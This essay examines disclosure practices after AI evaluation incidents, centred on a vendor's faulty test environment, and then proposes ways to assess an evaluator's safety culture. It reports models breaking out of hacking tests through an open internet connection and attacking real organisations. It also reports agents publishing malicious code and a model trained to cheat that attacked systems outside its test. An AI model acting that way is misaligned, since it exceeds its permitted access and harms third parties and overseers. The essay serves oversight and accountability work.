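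This is historical evidence about military commands, and it can't show how much safer they would have been with less secrecy. The 1979 alarm involved different people and newer computers, and might have happened even if everyone at NORAD had studied the earlier alarm. The US also avoided an accidental nuclear war, which an optimistic reader could take as a sign that its safeguards worked. Sagan's study is still a good reason to be suspicious when the people who decide what is too dangerous to publish would also be embarrassed by its publication.

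Lessons can fail to spread even when no one is keeping them secret. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, recommended new instructions for all its customers. The company was the organisation best placed to pass on the lesson, but it had still not sent the instructions in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and the core partly melted.

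### One testing fault, four AI companies

The security company Irregular was a supplier in a similar position in spring 2026, when it ran hacking tests for several AI developers. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had a live connection. Some models used it to find real organisations and break into their systems. In most cases, the models apparently believed that these organisations were part of the exercise.

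Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which initially knew the connection was open. Anthropic had written instructions for a closed environment, but Irregular had supplied an open one. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the records more thoroughly. This was structural secrecy, in that the facts were available inside the two companies but no one had put them together.

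Other ordinary arrangements helped to hide the fault. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large effort to strengthen its security that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had generally run automated checks only after tests had finished, and only on a sample of the records. Irregular explained that monitoring tools are of limited use in hacking tests because nearly everything the model is supposed to do looks like an attack. The incidents also tended to happen late in a test, after hundreds of steps.

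The discovery began when OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken out of one of OpenAI's own tests and into Hugging Face. Anthropic started searching its records two days later, found its three incidents by the following day, and notified Irregular on 27 July. By the end of the month, Irregular had told the other affected developers. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. Within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, everyone who had used the faulty tests apparently knew about the fault.

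The public found out much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 4 August, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), and Meta confirmed its case the same week. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, says a Meta spokesperson stated that the company had learned of the case from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

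On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any other client. A week later, Irregular published its own account. On 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had informed the relevant developers in late July.

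### Irregular's reasons and its critics' reply

Irregular gave several reasons for the timing and content of its report. It had waited for its customers to comment publicly "out of respect for their respective processes". It concentrated on its own testing environment because its customers had already published most of the facts. Its investigation was still under way. It also argued that organisations should share detailed evidence, such as records of what a model did, only under rules agreed in advance.

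Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. It wrote that the cases came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this reasoning in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He pointed out that separate incidents can share a cause. He also complained that the report lacked dates, the names of people responsible for the corrections, and any way to verify improvements independently. He said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

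Woodward noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for one mistake. In the incident Irregular discussed most, a fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular blamed human oversight, but also said that the website was not widely known and, in its list of lessons, that new websites can appear after someone has designed a test. These explanations call for different remedies. Rechecking names before every test would help if the website was new, but would help less if staff had searched carelessly the first time.

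Irregular described how hard monitoring is, but Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought the company should have solved that problem before it offered the service.

The Record was mistaken in reporting that Irregular had not said whether it notified the organisations its tests had harmed. Irregular's post states that it made sure they were notified. Calling related events one incident isn't necessarily evasive. AISI wrote that the 19 actions its agents took in July "were not separate incidents", but it also published the number.

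Irregular's phrase "a single evaluation scenario" is harder to defend, because Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may define "scenario" differently, or Irregular may have meant only the incident that several customers shared. An outsider can't reconcile the two accounts. One faulty connection could explain all of the cases, but then the shared cause would be the connection rather than the scenario.

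Irregular's statement about timing also looks wrong in hindsight. In the summary of its August report, Irregular wrote that the report followed comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment for another month. If Irregular told Google in late July, as Constantin's account indicates, it already knew of a fourth customer. Further down, Irregular wrote more carefully that it had given "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures. Anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that the list of affected companies was complete.

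Irregular may have had a contract that forbade it to identify Google, in which case it was right not to do so. But it could have written that confidentiality prevented it from discussing other clients, instead of suggesting that it had none.

The different kinds of secrecy account for different gaps in Irregular's report. Irregular had a legitimate reason not to name the organisations its tests had harmed, because their systems were evidently easy to attack. Confidentiality probably explains why the report left out Google, and might also explain why it gave no total, since a total higher than the number of public cases would have revealed another client. That reason weakened considerably once all four developers had spoken, but no published total has been found since.

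Embarrassment could also explain the missing total, although the commercial effect of the disclosures is unclear. Globes' *ה-Ai ברח מהמעבדה של חברה ישראלית. מי אשם?* argued that the disclosures were free advertising because they revealed that the biggest AI companies were Irregular's clients. Without seeing the contracts or internal discussions, outsiders can't say how much Irregular was protecting its clients rather than itself.

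The staggered disclosures also made the events look worse in one respect. For weeks, the public heard about what seemed to be separate breakouts at different companies. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would mainly be evidence of what models can do, whereas a fault at one supplier is evidence of how developers manage suppliers. A developer that believed the breakouts were separate might have spent August retraining its model when it needed to check its contractors' networks.

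### What AISI and METR revealed

AISI and METR published accounts of their own incidents the same summer, and both were more specific than Irregular's.

| | AISI | Irregular | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | No total | Two incidents |
| AI companies involved | Names the models and their developers | Does not name the customers or models | Does not name the company whose credits were stolen |
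| Time from discovery to publication | One week | About two and a half weeks | About four to five months |
| Outside check | Intended a review by METR | None mentioned | Consultants validated its findings on the first incident |
| AI companies' influence on publication | Not stated in its summary | Waited for customers' comments | Several companies read the post first |

AISI published a technical report as well as its summary. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the report runs to 35 pages and sets out five factors that may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. Outsiders can use AISI's figures to compare models, calculate how often the behaviour occurred, and check later statements against the first. AISI also admitted that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner.

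AISI may have found it easier to be open than Irregular did. It is a public body, so it had no paying client to protect. Its agents had also acted on the public website GitHub, where a software maintainer and at least one member of the public had already examined the malicious code, so staff could not have counted on keeping the incident quiet. Even so, the report does not describe how AISI's managers discussed the risk beforehand, and readers must still rely on AISI's own claim that it found every incident.

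At the end of its post, METR discloses that it showed the text to several AI companies it works with and made "some minor wording changes" in response. Few organisations disclose this. There are good reasons to let a company read a report before publication. It may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. METR also handles these companies' confidential information, and they may notice a trade secret that its staff missed.

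Readers learn from the disclosure that the companies had an opportunity to influence the post, but not which companies they were, which words changed or what METR refused to change. Even a minor edit can matter. In a hypothetical case, changing "we failed to notice" to "we did not immediately notice" would make a three-week delay sound much shorter. Nothing suggests that METR made such a change.

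METR could make the review process easier to judge by publishing a short list of the changes to the draft and the reason for each. Where the original words were confidential, it could write "removed a detail about a company's systems". It could also limit companies to correcting errors and identifying secrets, with no right to object to a conclusion. Neither measure would reveal anything METR left out of the first draft because it knew the companies would read it, and an evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to leave things out.

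### The case for secrecy

A detailed account of how a model broke into a company's network would also show a criminal how to do it. Removing the most dangerous paragraph may not be enough, because a skilled reader can often work out the missing step from the rest. ISED therefore advises evaluators to consider what someone could infer from a publication, as well as what it states.

Openness can also ruin a test. Publishing the questions lets outsiders inspect them thoroughly, but the test is then no longer a reliable way to learn about new models.

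Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers because they often have access to models with their safety filters switched off. METR believes that the hackers who targeted it in May might have wanted access to frontier models. Publishing a full account of where an evaluator keeps its credentials, who uses them and how its monitoring failed would help the next attacker.

Developers also have reason to worry about carelessness by honest evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with partial access to a model's internal workings might be able to deduce its size and architecture. Someone who reviews several companies can carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. If developers can't trust evaluators with such information, they will share less of it. Evaluators who insisted on publishing everything could therefore end up with less to publish than those who accepted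 some confidentiality.

Secrecy also helps evaluators get honest answers. An engineer may tell an evaluator that a safeguard rarely works, but only if the evaluator will not quote her. Air accident investigators face the same problem, so international rules restrict the release of witness statements. Victims deserve protection too. Anthropic said it was withholding most of its records of the three incidents for the time being to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

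Publishing the number of incidents can hurt the evaluators that look hardest for them. If clients avoid whoever reports the most, evaluators will learn to search less.

These arguments make a strong case for keeping attack methods, test questions, raw records and sources' names private. They are much weaker for basic facts about an incident, such as how many runs went wrong, when it happened and whether the evaluator informed the victims. A criminal gains nothing from learning that a fault affected six runs. An evaluator can also publish how many tests it checked, so that readers don't mistake a thorough search for a bad record.

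Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of the risks of outside access with safeguards other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens, secure reading rooms and background checks. An evaluator working under these safeguards would find it harder to justify complete silence about its work.

### Audit cards

Reports on AI systems often leave out facts that carry no security risk. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Only three described matters such as how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly covered the arrangements for people who took the tests for comparison with the AI. Seven specified what access and resources the evaluators had, and none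 described what would make its findings out of date.

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish an "audit card", either separately or as part of a report. The card would state who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators could black out sensitive details, and readers would at least see that something was missing.

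An audit card would work best against contractual confidentiality and forgetfulness, because readers would ask why a space had been left blank. It would not have exposed Irregular's faulty connection, because Irregular and its clients believed that the tests were offline and would have said so on the card. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a card's contents, and that small evaluators may not have time to fill one in. Governments and companies have done little to encourage the practice. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the evaluation process, and two for disclosure about the evaluators' access and resources.

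### Publishing later

An evaluator can withhold dangerous details temporarily instead of keeping them secret forever. Software security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The company has time to repair the flaw but cannot postpone publication indefinitely.

By that standard, seven weeks was not slow. If Irregular had set a 90-day limit in late July, it would have expired in late October, after all four developers had disclosed their incidents. But Irregular had fixed its fault before the first disclosure, so the delay protected the public less than it would have if the fault had still been unrepaired.

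A better arrangement would be to issue a warning before the full report. A company in Irregular's position could inform its clients and then immediately announce, without naming anyone, that a fault had given models unintended internet access, that it affected more than one client, and that a full account would follow by a certain date. Other evaluators could then check their own connections while the clients finished their investigations. Clients would have to agree to such announcements in their contracts, since few will welcome one during a crisis.

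### Sharing in confidence

Evaluators could also share lessons privately, as US aviation does. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA's role matters because a pilot might not confess to the agency that can suspend her licence.

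After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which shares reports of problems between plants. It was a direct response to failures like the one after the Davis-Besse incident, which the supplier knew about but its other customers did not.

AI evaluators could build something similar around the network of government institutes. ISED suggests sharing different levels of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer concerned. An evaluator that found a fault could send the network a description without the client's name. But there are so few evaluators and developers that other members might guess the name anyway.

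Evaluators also have to share some information with their own clients. The SC Media commentary that proposed "receipts" for evaluations also proposed giving clients a "retrospective right" to hear about faults discovered later. Irregular informed its affected clients in late July, but a contract would make such notice mandatory.

Anthropic's work in August shows why the details of incidents matter. The company built simulations that drew on the incidents at AISI and Hugging Face, and thanked OpenAI for publishing details of the Hugging Face incident. It then tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat, and the model attacked simulated systems outside its test. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Researchers could not have built such a test from a report that mentioned only "a handful" of unspecified cases.

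Private sharing can improve evaluators' work without informing the public. It can also become a comfortable arrangement in which members know about one another's failures and nobody outside can ask why they keep happening. A confidential system should therefore regularly publish totals and general lessons, as NASA does for aviation.

### Reviewers with clearance

An outside reviewer could examine the secret material on the public's behalf. The US has used this approach for its nuclear weapons plants since 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's staff have security clearances, inspect the plants and publish safety recommendations without the classified details. The board can't order a plant to change, but the energy secretary has to respond publicly to its recommendations.

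Anthropic planned something similar for its three incidents. In July, it was discussing an independent review with METR, with access to all the records and some access to the models. A reviewer with every record could settle questions that readers of the public accounts cannot, such as how many scenarios were involved. But METR depends on Anthropic for model access, so a reviewer without that dependence would be more convincing.

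The terms of such a review matter as much as the reviewer's clearance. If the company can veto the conclusions, readers are no better off. A reviewer should be free to publish its judgement and say what it asked for and did not receive. It should also be free to say when it thinks the company has classified merely embarrassing information as dangerous.

### Duties to report and protection for staff

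The law can require disclosure when an organisation would rather keep quiet. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". It is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met the legal definitions. The duty falls on developers, so an outside evaluator that discovers a fault in its own tests may not have to report it.

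Protection for whistleblowers has a similar gap. California's SB 53 protects large AI developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, if they report a serious danger. It does not cover an outside evaluator's staff, who would have to rely on more general employment law. The EU's whistleblowing rules are broader and can protect people who work for a company's contractors, but only if they report certain breaches of EU law. An evaluator's employee who thinks a report is misleading might not be able to show that it breaks any law. Evaluators could fill part of this gap by stating in their employment contracts that no confidentiality clause prevents staff from reporting a safety concern to a regulator.

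Whistleblowing works when someone knows about a problem and others want to hide it, so it is most useful against reputational secrecy and the misuse of contracts. It does little against structural secrecy. Before Anthropic searched its records in July, apparently nobody there or at Irregular knew that the testing environment was open, so even the best legal protection would not have led anyone to report it.

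## How to assess whether an evaluator's culture has changed

To tell whether an evaluation body has changed since a failure, an assessor has to find both the problems its staff hide and the ones they no longer notice. This takes at least two visits, because one visit cannot show a change.

Six methods can help. Reading documents takes the least effort but reveals the least about how people behave. The most demanding method is to plant faults in the work and see whether staff catch them. The examples below come mainly from aviation and nuclear regulators, which, like AI evaluators, judge how safely other organisations work.

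### Reading the documents

An assessor can score an evaluator's policies, test plans and risk decisions against a fixed list of questions, such as whether a policy names the person who can stop a test.

One detailed example concerns AI developers rather than evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

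These scores are based on published text, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or fail to do what it promised. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company could earn full marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacked the necessary expertise.

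A company can rewrite a document much faster than it can change its culture. A company with the median score could triple that score by copying its competitors' best passages, without anyone there working differently. The law can also discourage frankness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

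The scores also depend on who does the scoring. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which finished third.

Documents are more useful when an assessor compares one version with the next. Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. An assessor can keep dated copies of an evaluator's public policies and list every place where "will" has become "may". The assessor needs no permission to do this, and the list shows when the stated standard changed. To learn whether staff follow that standard, the assessor has to ask them or watch them.

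### Surveying staff

In an anonymous survey, an outside firm asks all staff the same questions at regular intervals and reports the share of favourable answers. The survey measures safety climate rather than culture.

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the research organisation MITRE surveyed the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. About 25% of the 7,100 people in the Aviation Safety division replied, according to FlightGlobal. MITRE also interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders and held focus groups.

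*FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (Bloomberg News, 2020) reports that only 39% of survey respondents thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on the FAA's safety decisions. Nearly half disagreed that the agency bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. Many employees said that companies complained to senior managers or Congress about staff who got in their way. In a Reuters report, Shepardson (2020) quoted one employee who summed up the message as "Don't rock the boat with Boeing."

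So few people replied that it is hard to say how common these views were. If exactly half of those who replied were critical, the true share of critics in the division could be anywhere from 12.5%, if none of the non-respondents agreed with them, to 87.5%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. People with complaints may have been keener to reply. But the Office of Senator Cantwell noted that the accompanying report described staff who were too afraid of retribution to raise safety issues, and such people may also avoid surveys.

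Outsiders had trouble getting the results. A list of records from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee dates MITRE's draft report to 28 February 2020, but Congress and the press did not receive the findings until 7 August. Congress later required the FAA to survey these staff every year. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2022) was supposed to draw on the FAA's culture assessments, but it had to rely on press accounts of the 2019 survey because its committee had still not seen the survey itself.

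The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a longer record. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, has commissioned seven staff surveys since 1998. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) gives response rates of 56% in 1998, 53% in 2002, 71% in 2005, 87% in 2009, 79% in 2012, 70% in 2015 and 76% in 2020, when 2,132 of 2,802 employees replied. If half of those who replied in 2020 had held some opinion, the share of all staff who held it would have been between 38% and 62%, a much narrower range than the FAA's.

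The 2020 results were the most worrying in the series. Scores fell in all 12 categories that the surveyors could compare with 2015, and nine of the falls were statistically significant. Senior and middle managers gave much more favourable answers than the staff below them, so the NRC would have learned little about its problems by surveying only managers.

A single percentage can easily mislead. Fewer than half of the answers about the quality of the NRC's work were favourable, but that was still nine points above the average for US organisations. Comparisons over time have problems too. Between 2015 and 2020, the surveyors cut the questionnaire from 127 questions to 80 and merged some categories, and the number of people they invited fell by almost a quarter.

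Managers can inflate the results of a staff survey by holding it just after good news, dropping questions that scored badly, or letting staff know that a poor result could cost the organisation money. An evaluator can make this harder by fixing a core set of questions in advance and publishing their wording with the response rate. The questions should cover choices between safety and other goals, as the National Academies advise. Staff would find it harder to give a merely polite answer to "In the past three months, did you see a test continue after an event that should have stopped it?" than to "Does your employer care about safety?"

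Even a survey answered honestly may not predict the accidents that matter most. The National Academies cite research in which safety culture predicted accidents and injuries, but that research mostly concerned harm to individual workers. The link with major accidents, which are more like a model escaping from a test, needs more study.

### Interviews and observation

Interviews can show why people answered as they did. Before the 2020 survey, the firm that ran it held 13 interviews and four focus groups at the NRC. Some people described a strong safety culture and others said there was none. Staff feared that a new approach to reviewing risks would reduce the focus on safety, whereas leaders thought it would save effort without lowering standards. Some leaders also believed that fear of reprisal was less of a problem than before, and that tight schedules could now be causing disagreements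 about risk. An AI evaluator that found the same would know to examine its deadlines before its complaints procedure.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop that the think tank, which promotes nuclear innovation, held in June 2025 with former NRC commissioners, senior leaders and staff. Participants could repeat what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. This rule encourages candour, but readers cannot tell how many people held each view or whether the participants were typical.

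Observation takes longer, but of the methods the National Academies compare, a long stay among the staff best reveals unspoken assumptions. It is also expensive and hard for another researcher to repeat. At an AI evaluator, the most useful places to watch would be the meeting that approves a hacking test and the control room on the test's last day, when staff have the most to lose by stopping.

Managers can undermine both methods by choosing cheerful interviewees or coaching them, and anyone may behave better in front of a visitor. The assessor should pick names at random from the staff list and include people who have left. It also helps to ask about a particular event, such as the last test the interviewee wanted to stop, because the assessor can compare the answer with the test's records.

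Two assessors can also judge the same scene differently. The FAA had this problem with its inspectors, who had no guidance on how to judge an airline's safety culture. The FAA reports that researchers then developed and tested more detailed descriptions for inspectors to use. They matched these to a safety culture model from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the FAA's *Safety Culture Assessment*. Without a written scale of this kind, an apparent change in an AI evaluator's culture may only reflect a change of assessor.

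The IAEA also reviews nuclear regulators. At a government's invitation, it sends a team of senior regulators from other countries, who study documents, interview staff and accompany inspectors. A team usually returns a few years later to see what the regulator has done about the recommendations. AI evaluators could arrange similar follow-up visits.

A reassuring report from a visiting review team doesn't prove much about culture. A team that visited Japan in 2007 reported that the country had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, although the team wanted the safety bodies' roles to be clearer. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the IAEA concluded that the regulators' culture had contributed to it.

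### Counting near misses

Near-miss reports record events rather than opinions, but a higher number may only mean that staff are more open, as in Edmondson's hospital study. To tell whether near misses are more frequent, an assessor needs a second count that does not depend on staff reporting them.

In an invented example, staff at an evaluation body report 4 near misses in the year before a reform and 12 in the year after it. An outside team then searches the complete records of every test from both years, using one written definition of a near miss. It finds 20 in the first year and 24 in the second, including all the ones staff reported. Staff reported 4 out of 20 near misses (20%) before the reform and 12 out of 24 (50%) after it.

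Reports tripled while near misses rose by only a fifth, so most of the increase in reports came from better reporting. Whether the work became more dangerous depends on how many tests the body ran. If it ran 100 in the first year and 150 in the second, near misses fell from 20 to 16 per 100 tests.

The counts are small, so luck could still explain part of the change. The 95% intervals for the share reported are about 8–42% and 31–69%, which overlap slightly. A third year of data would make the conclusion safer.

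The outside team may also miss some events. Suppose the 24 near misses it found in the second year include only ten of the 12 that staff reported. Staff therefore reported ten of the team's 24, or 42%. If the two searches were independent, there were about 12 × 24 / 10, or 29, near misses in total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious events and miss the same subtle ones.

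An evaluation body can lower its near-miss count by narrowing the definition of a near miss or by filing events under "expected model behaviour". It can also submit many trivial reports to look open. The outside team should keep using the first year's definition and reclassify a sample of events itself.

The number of reports staff file is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. After the 737 MAX survey, the FAA set up a confidential system through which safety staff could report problems without punishment. By January 2022 it had received about 400 reports. Even if each came from a different person, only about 6% of the staff had used it, and the National Academies had no analysis of what the reports contained.

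Records of dissent have the same weakness. NRC staff can formally object to a document they have worked on by filing a non-concurrence. In a letter of 18 September 2026 about the NRC's sweeping rule changes, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories asked for every non-concurrence staff had filed. Serious objections would be informative, but an absence of objections could mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object. In the 2020 survey, fewer than half of the answers about the NRC's processes for differing views were favourable.

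### Checking practice against procedure

The assessor can also compare finished work with the rules that staff were supposed to follow. This is the best way to find practical drift, but the rules must be specific enough to check the work against.

Government institutes have published guidance for a common kind of AI test, in which software grades a model's answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also tells evaluators to compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

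An assessor could choose ten recent evaluations at random and ask for these records without notice. For each one, the assessor would check whether the human comparison took place and regrade a few answers. File histories would show whether staff wrote the log during the test or afterwards. New York State's Comptroller checked New York City's reviews of hiring audits in a similar way.

Ten evaluations is a small sample. Even if all ten have complete records, up to about a quarter of the body's other evaluations could have records missing.

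Staff can prepare for this check if they know which files the assessor will ask for, so the assessor has to choose them at random, as was done for the back-checks in Gujarat. Staff can also follow the procedure exactly without caring whether it works. The guide doesn't cover tests of AI agents or attempts to break a model's safeguards, so a body that runs hacking tests needs another procedure for its most dangerous work.

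### Planting faults

The last method is to introduce a fault deliberately and see whether anyone catches it. In airport security, for example, software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

At an AI evaluator, an assessor and one senior staff member would agree on a secret list of faults to plant. They might make the grading software mark some correct answers as wrong, set a ten-minute limit where the plan allows two hours, or add an overstated claim to a draft report. To test containment, they could open a connection to a harmless server that the assessor owns. Before anyone relied on the work, the senior staff member would have to remove every fault that reviewers had missed.

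Catching a fault takes skill as well as a good culture, so the assessor should record separately whether staff noticed the fault and whether they reported it or stopped the test. A researcher's silence after noticing an open connection is stronger evidence about the culture than a failure to notice it.

In a second invented example, reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults before a reform and 16 of 20 after it. The evaluator could truthfully announce that its catch rate had risen from 60% to 80%, but the 95% intervals for the true catch rate, about 39% to 78% before the reform and about 58% to 92% after it, overlap a great deal.

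Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real improvement, so it is better to compare the rounds directly. If reviewers had a 70% chance of catching each fault in both rounds, chance would produce a difference of four or more faults in either direction more than a fifth of the time. The result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

A standard formula gives the number of faults needed in each round:

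*n* ≈ [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true catch rates before and after the reform, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With rates of 60% and 80%, *n* is about 80. With only 20 faults per round, an assessor would detect this improvement about 28% of the time.

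The faults in the two rounds must also be equally hard to find. An evaluator that wanted to look better could plant easier ones in the second round. The assessor can prevent this by writing all 160 faults in advance and dividing them between the rounds at random. Staff may also learn what planted faults look like and search for those instead of real ones, or hear about the exercise from a colleague.

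Drills may also lead staff to assume that every odd connection is a test, and so to respond slowly to a real one. Staff should treat every fault as real until the assessor tells them otherwise.

### Special problems of small bodies

Most AI evaluators are far smaller than the FAA or the NRC, which makes several of these methods harder to use.

One problem with staff surveys is that it is hard to keep answers from small groups anonymous. NRC's *1st Level Subagency Comparison Report* (2016) lists an office where six people answered a government-wide staff survey, a response rate of 75%, which implies that only eight were invited. If all six had said that they feared reprisals, their manager would have known what each of them thought. Publishing averages for two overlapping groups can also expose a small group's answers. If a body of 30 publishes one average for all its staff and another for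 its 27 researchers, anyone can calculate the average for the three people in the security team.

To protect anonymity, an outside firm can hold the individual survey answers, publish results only for the whole body, and paraphrase written comments. Several evaluators could also run one survey together. But anonymity can become an excuse for withholding findings. When the NRC released a study of reprisals against its staff in 2018, it said it had blacked out some passages to protect their identities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* questions that reason. An outsider who had seen the full text could have said whether it was genuine.

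Small bodies also have few incidents, and one with two near misses a year cannot calculate a useful reporting rate. It can instead study each event closely and record the time between the first warning and the decision to stop. Regular drills would provide more of these times to compare.

Staff turnover can make a culture appear to have changed. An NRC commissioner told senators in 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. Suppose an evaluation body has 20 staff, of whom ten think it handles safety well. If five of the critics leave and are replaced by five newcomers whose first impression is good, approval rises from 50% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. At the NRC in 2020, staff with less than three years' service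 were in fact among the most satisfied.

To guard against this, the outside firm can give each person a private code and compare only the answers of people who took part both times. Interviews with departing staff would also show whether the body is losing the people who raise objections.

If a developer will not let an outside assessor read the confidential records of a test, the evaluation body can stage a practice evaluation of a model that anyone can download. The body's usual reviewers do the work, and the assessor plants faults in it. This exposes no company's secrets, and the assessor can plant many more faults than would be safe in real work. The practice evaluation needs a real deadline, however, or it will show only how staff work when they have plenty of time.

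### Choosing a baseline

An assessment needs a baseline measurement from before the change. It is usually too late to take one after a failure, and staff's memories of how things used to be are unreliable, so dated records are a better source. An assessor can check a sample of evaluations from the year before the failure against the procedures in force at the time, then do the same for later years.

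The baseline should cover more than the months just before the failure. An organisation that has had an unusually bad quarter will probably have a better one next, whether or not it reforms.

An assessment should also state what the body was trying to do. In its 2015 survey, the NRC Office of the Inspector General warned that the agency had been growing fast in 2009 and had since changed leadership and been reorganised. In 2025, the NRC announced a "strategic culture reform" to match a changed mission, which now includes enabling nuclear power as well as keeping reactors safe. If more staff say in a future survey that managers' decisions fit the agency's mission, that could mean that safety has improved or that the mission has moved away from safety. An AI institute would face the same difficulty if its government added economic growth to the institute's duties.

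### Measures to repeat

An evaluation body could adopt the following schedule. The intervals are suggestions, since nobody has tested them on AI evaluators.

| Measure | When to repeat it | Signs of decay | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and risk decisions | Every six months | Firm rules become optional, or staff copy old justifications into new decisions | Any outsider, for public documents |
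| Staff survey | Every year | Fewer people reply, or managers and staff disagree more | An outside firm |
| Interviews and observation | Every year, and after a serious incident | Nobody can remember when someone last delayed a test | An assessor who chooses whom to see |
| Near misses | Staff count every quarter, outsiders search every year | Staff report a smaller share of those found | A team with access to all test records |
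| Practice against procedure | Every six months, without notice | Staff skip reviews or write logs afterwards | An assessor who chooses the sample |
| Planted faults | Throughout the year | Staff catch fewer faults, or notice them and keep quiet | An assessor who keeps the list secret |

The National Academies suggest further warning signs, including missed audits, tolerance of routine errors and rising staff turnover. They recommend checking such indicators monthly or quarterly between surveys.

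Before the first round, the body should state publicly what result would bring the assessor back early, such as two missed reviews in a row. Otherwise managers can explain away each bad figure. Managers should also avoid combining the measures into a single score. If the survey results improve while reviewers catch fewer faults, an average would hide the decline, and the catch rate is the better guide to how well staff would handle a real fault.

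Company responses, which the Belfer Center counted, make a poor measure of an evaluator's culture because they depend far more on how developers behave.

### Who should do the checking

The National Academies want the organisation to keep control of the assessment and act on its results. If managers hand the whole task to a contractor, staff may conclude that the managers do not take it seriously. But outsiders have little reason to trust an organisation's assessment of itself.

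The NRC's inspector general commissions the survey from an outside firm, and managers are supposed to respond to the results. *Internal Safety Culture Update* (Borchardt, 2010) compares the findings of the NRC's own task force with those of the inspector general's 2009 survey.

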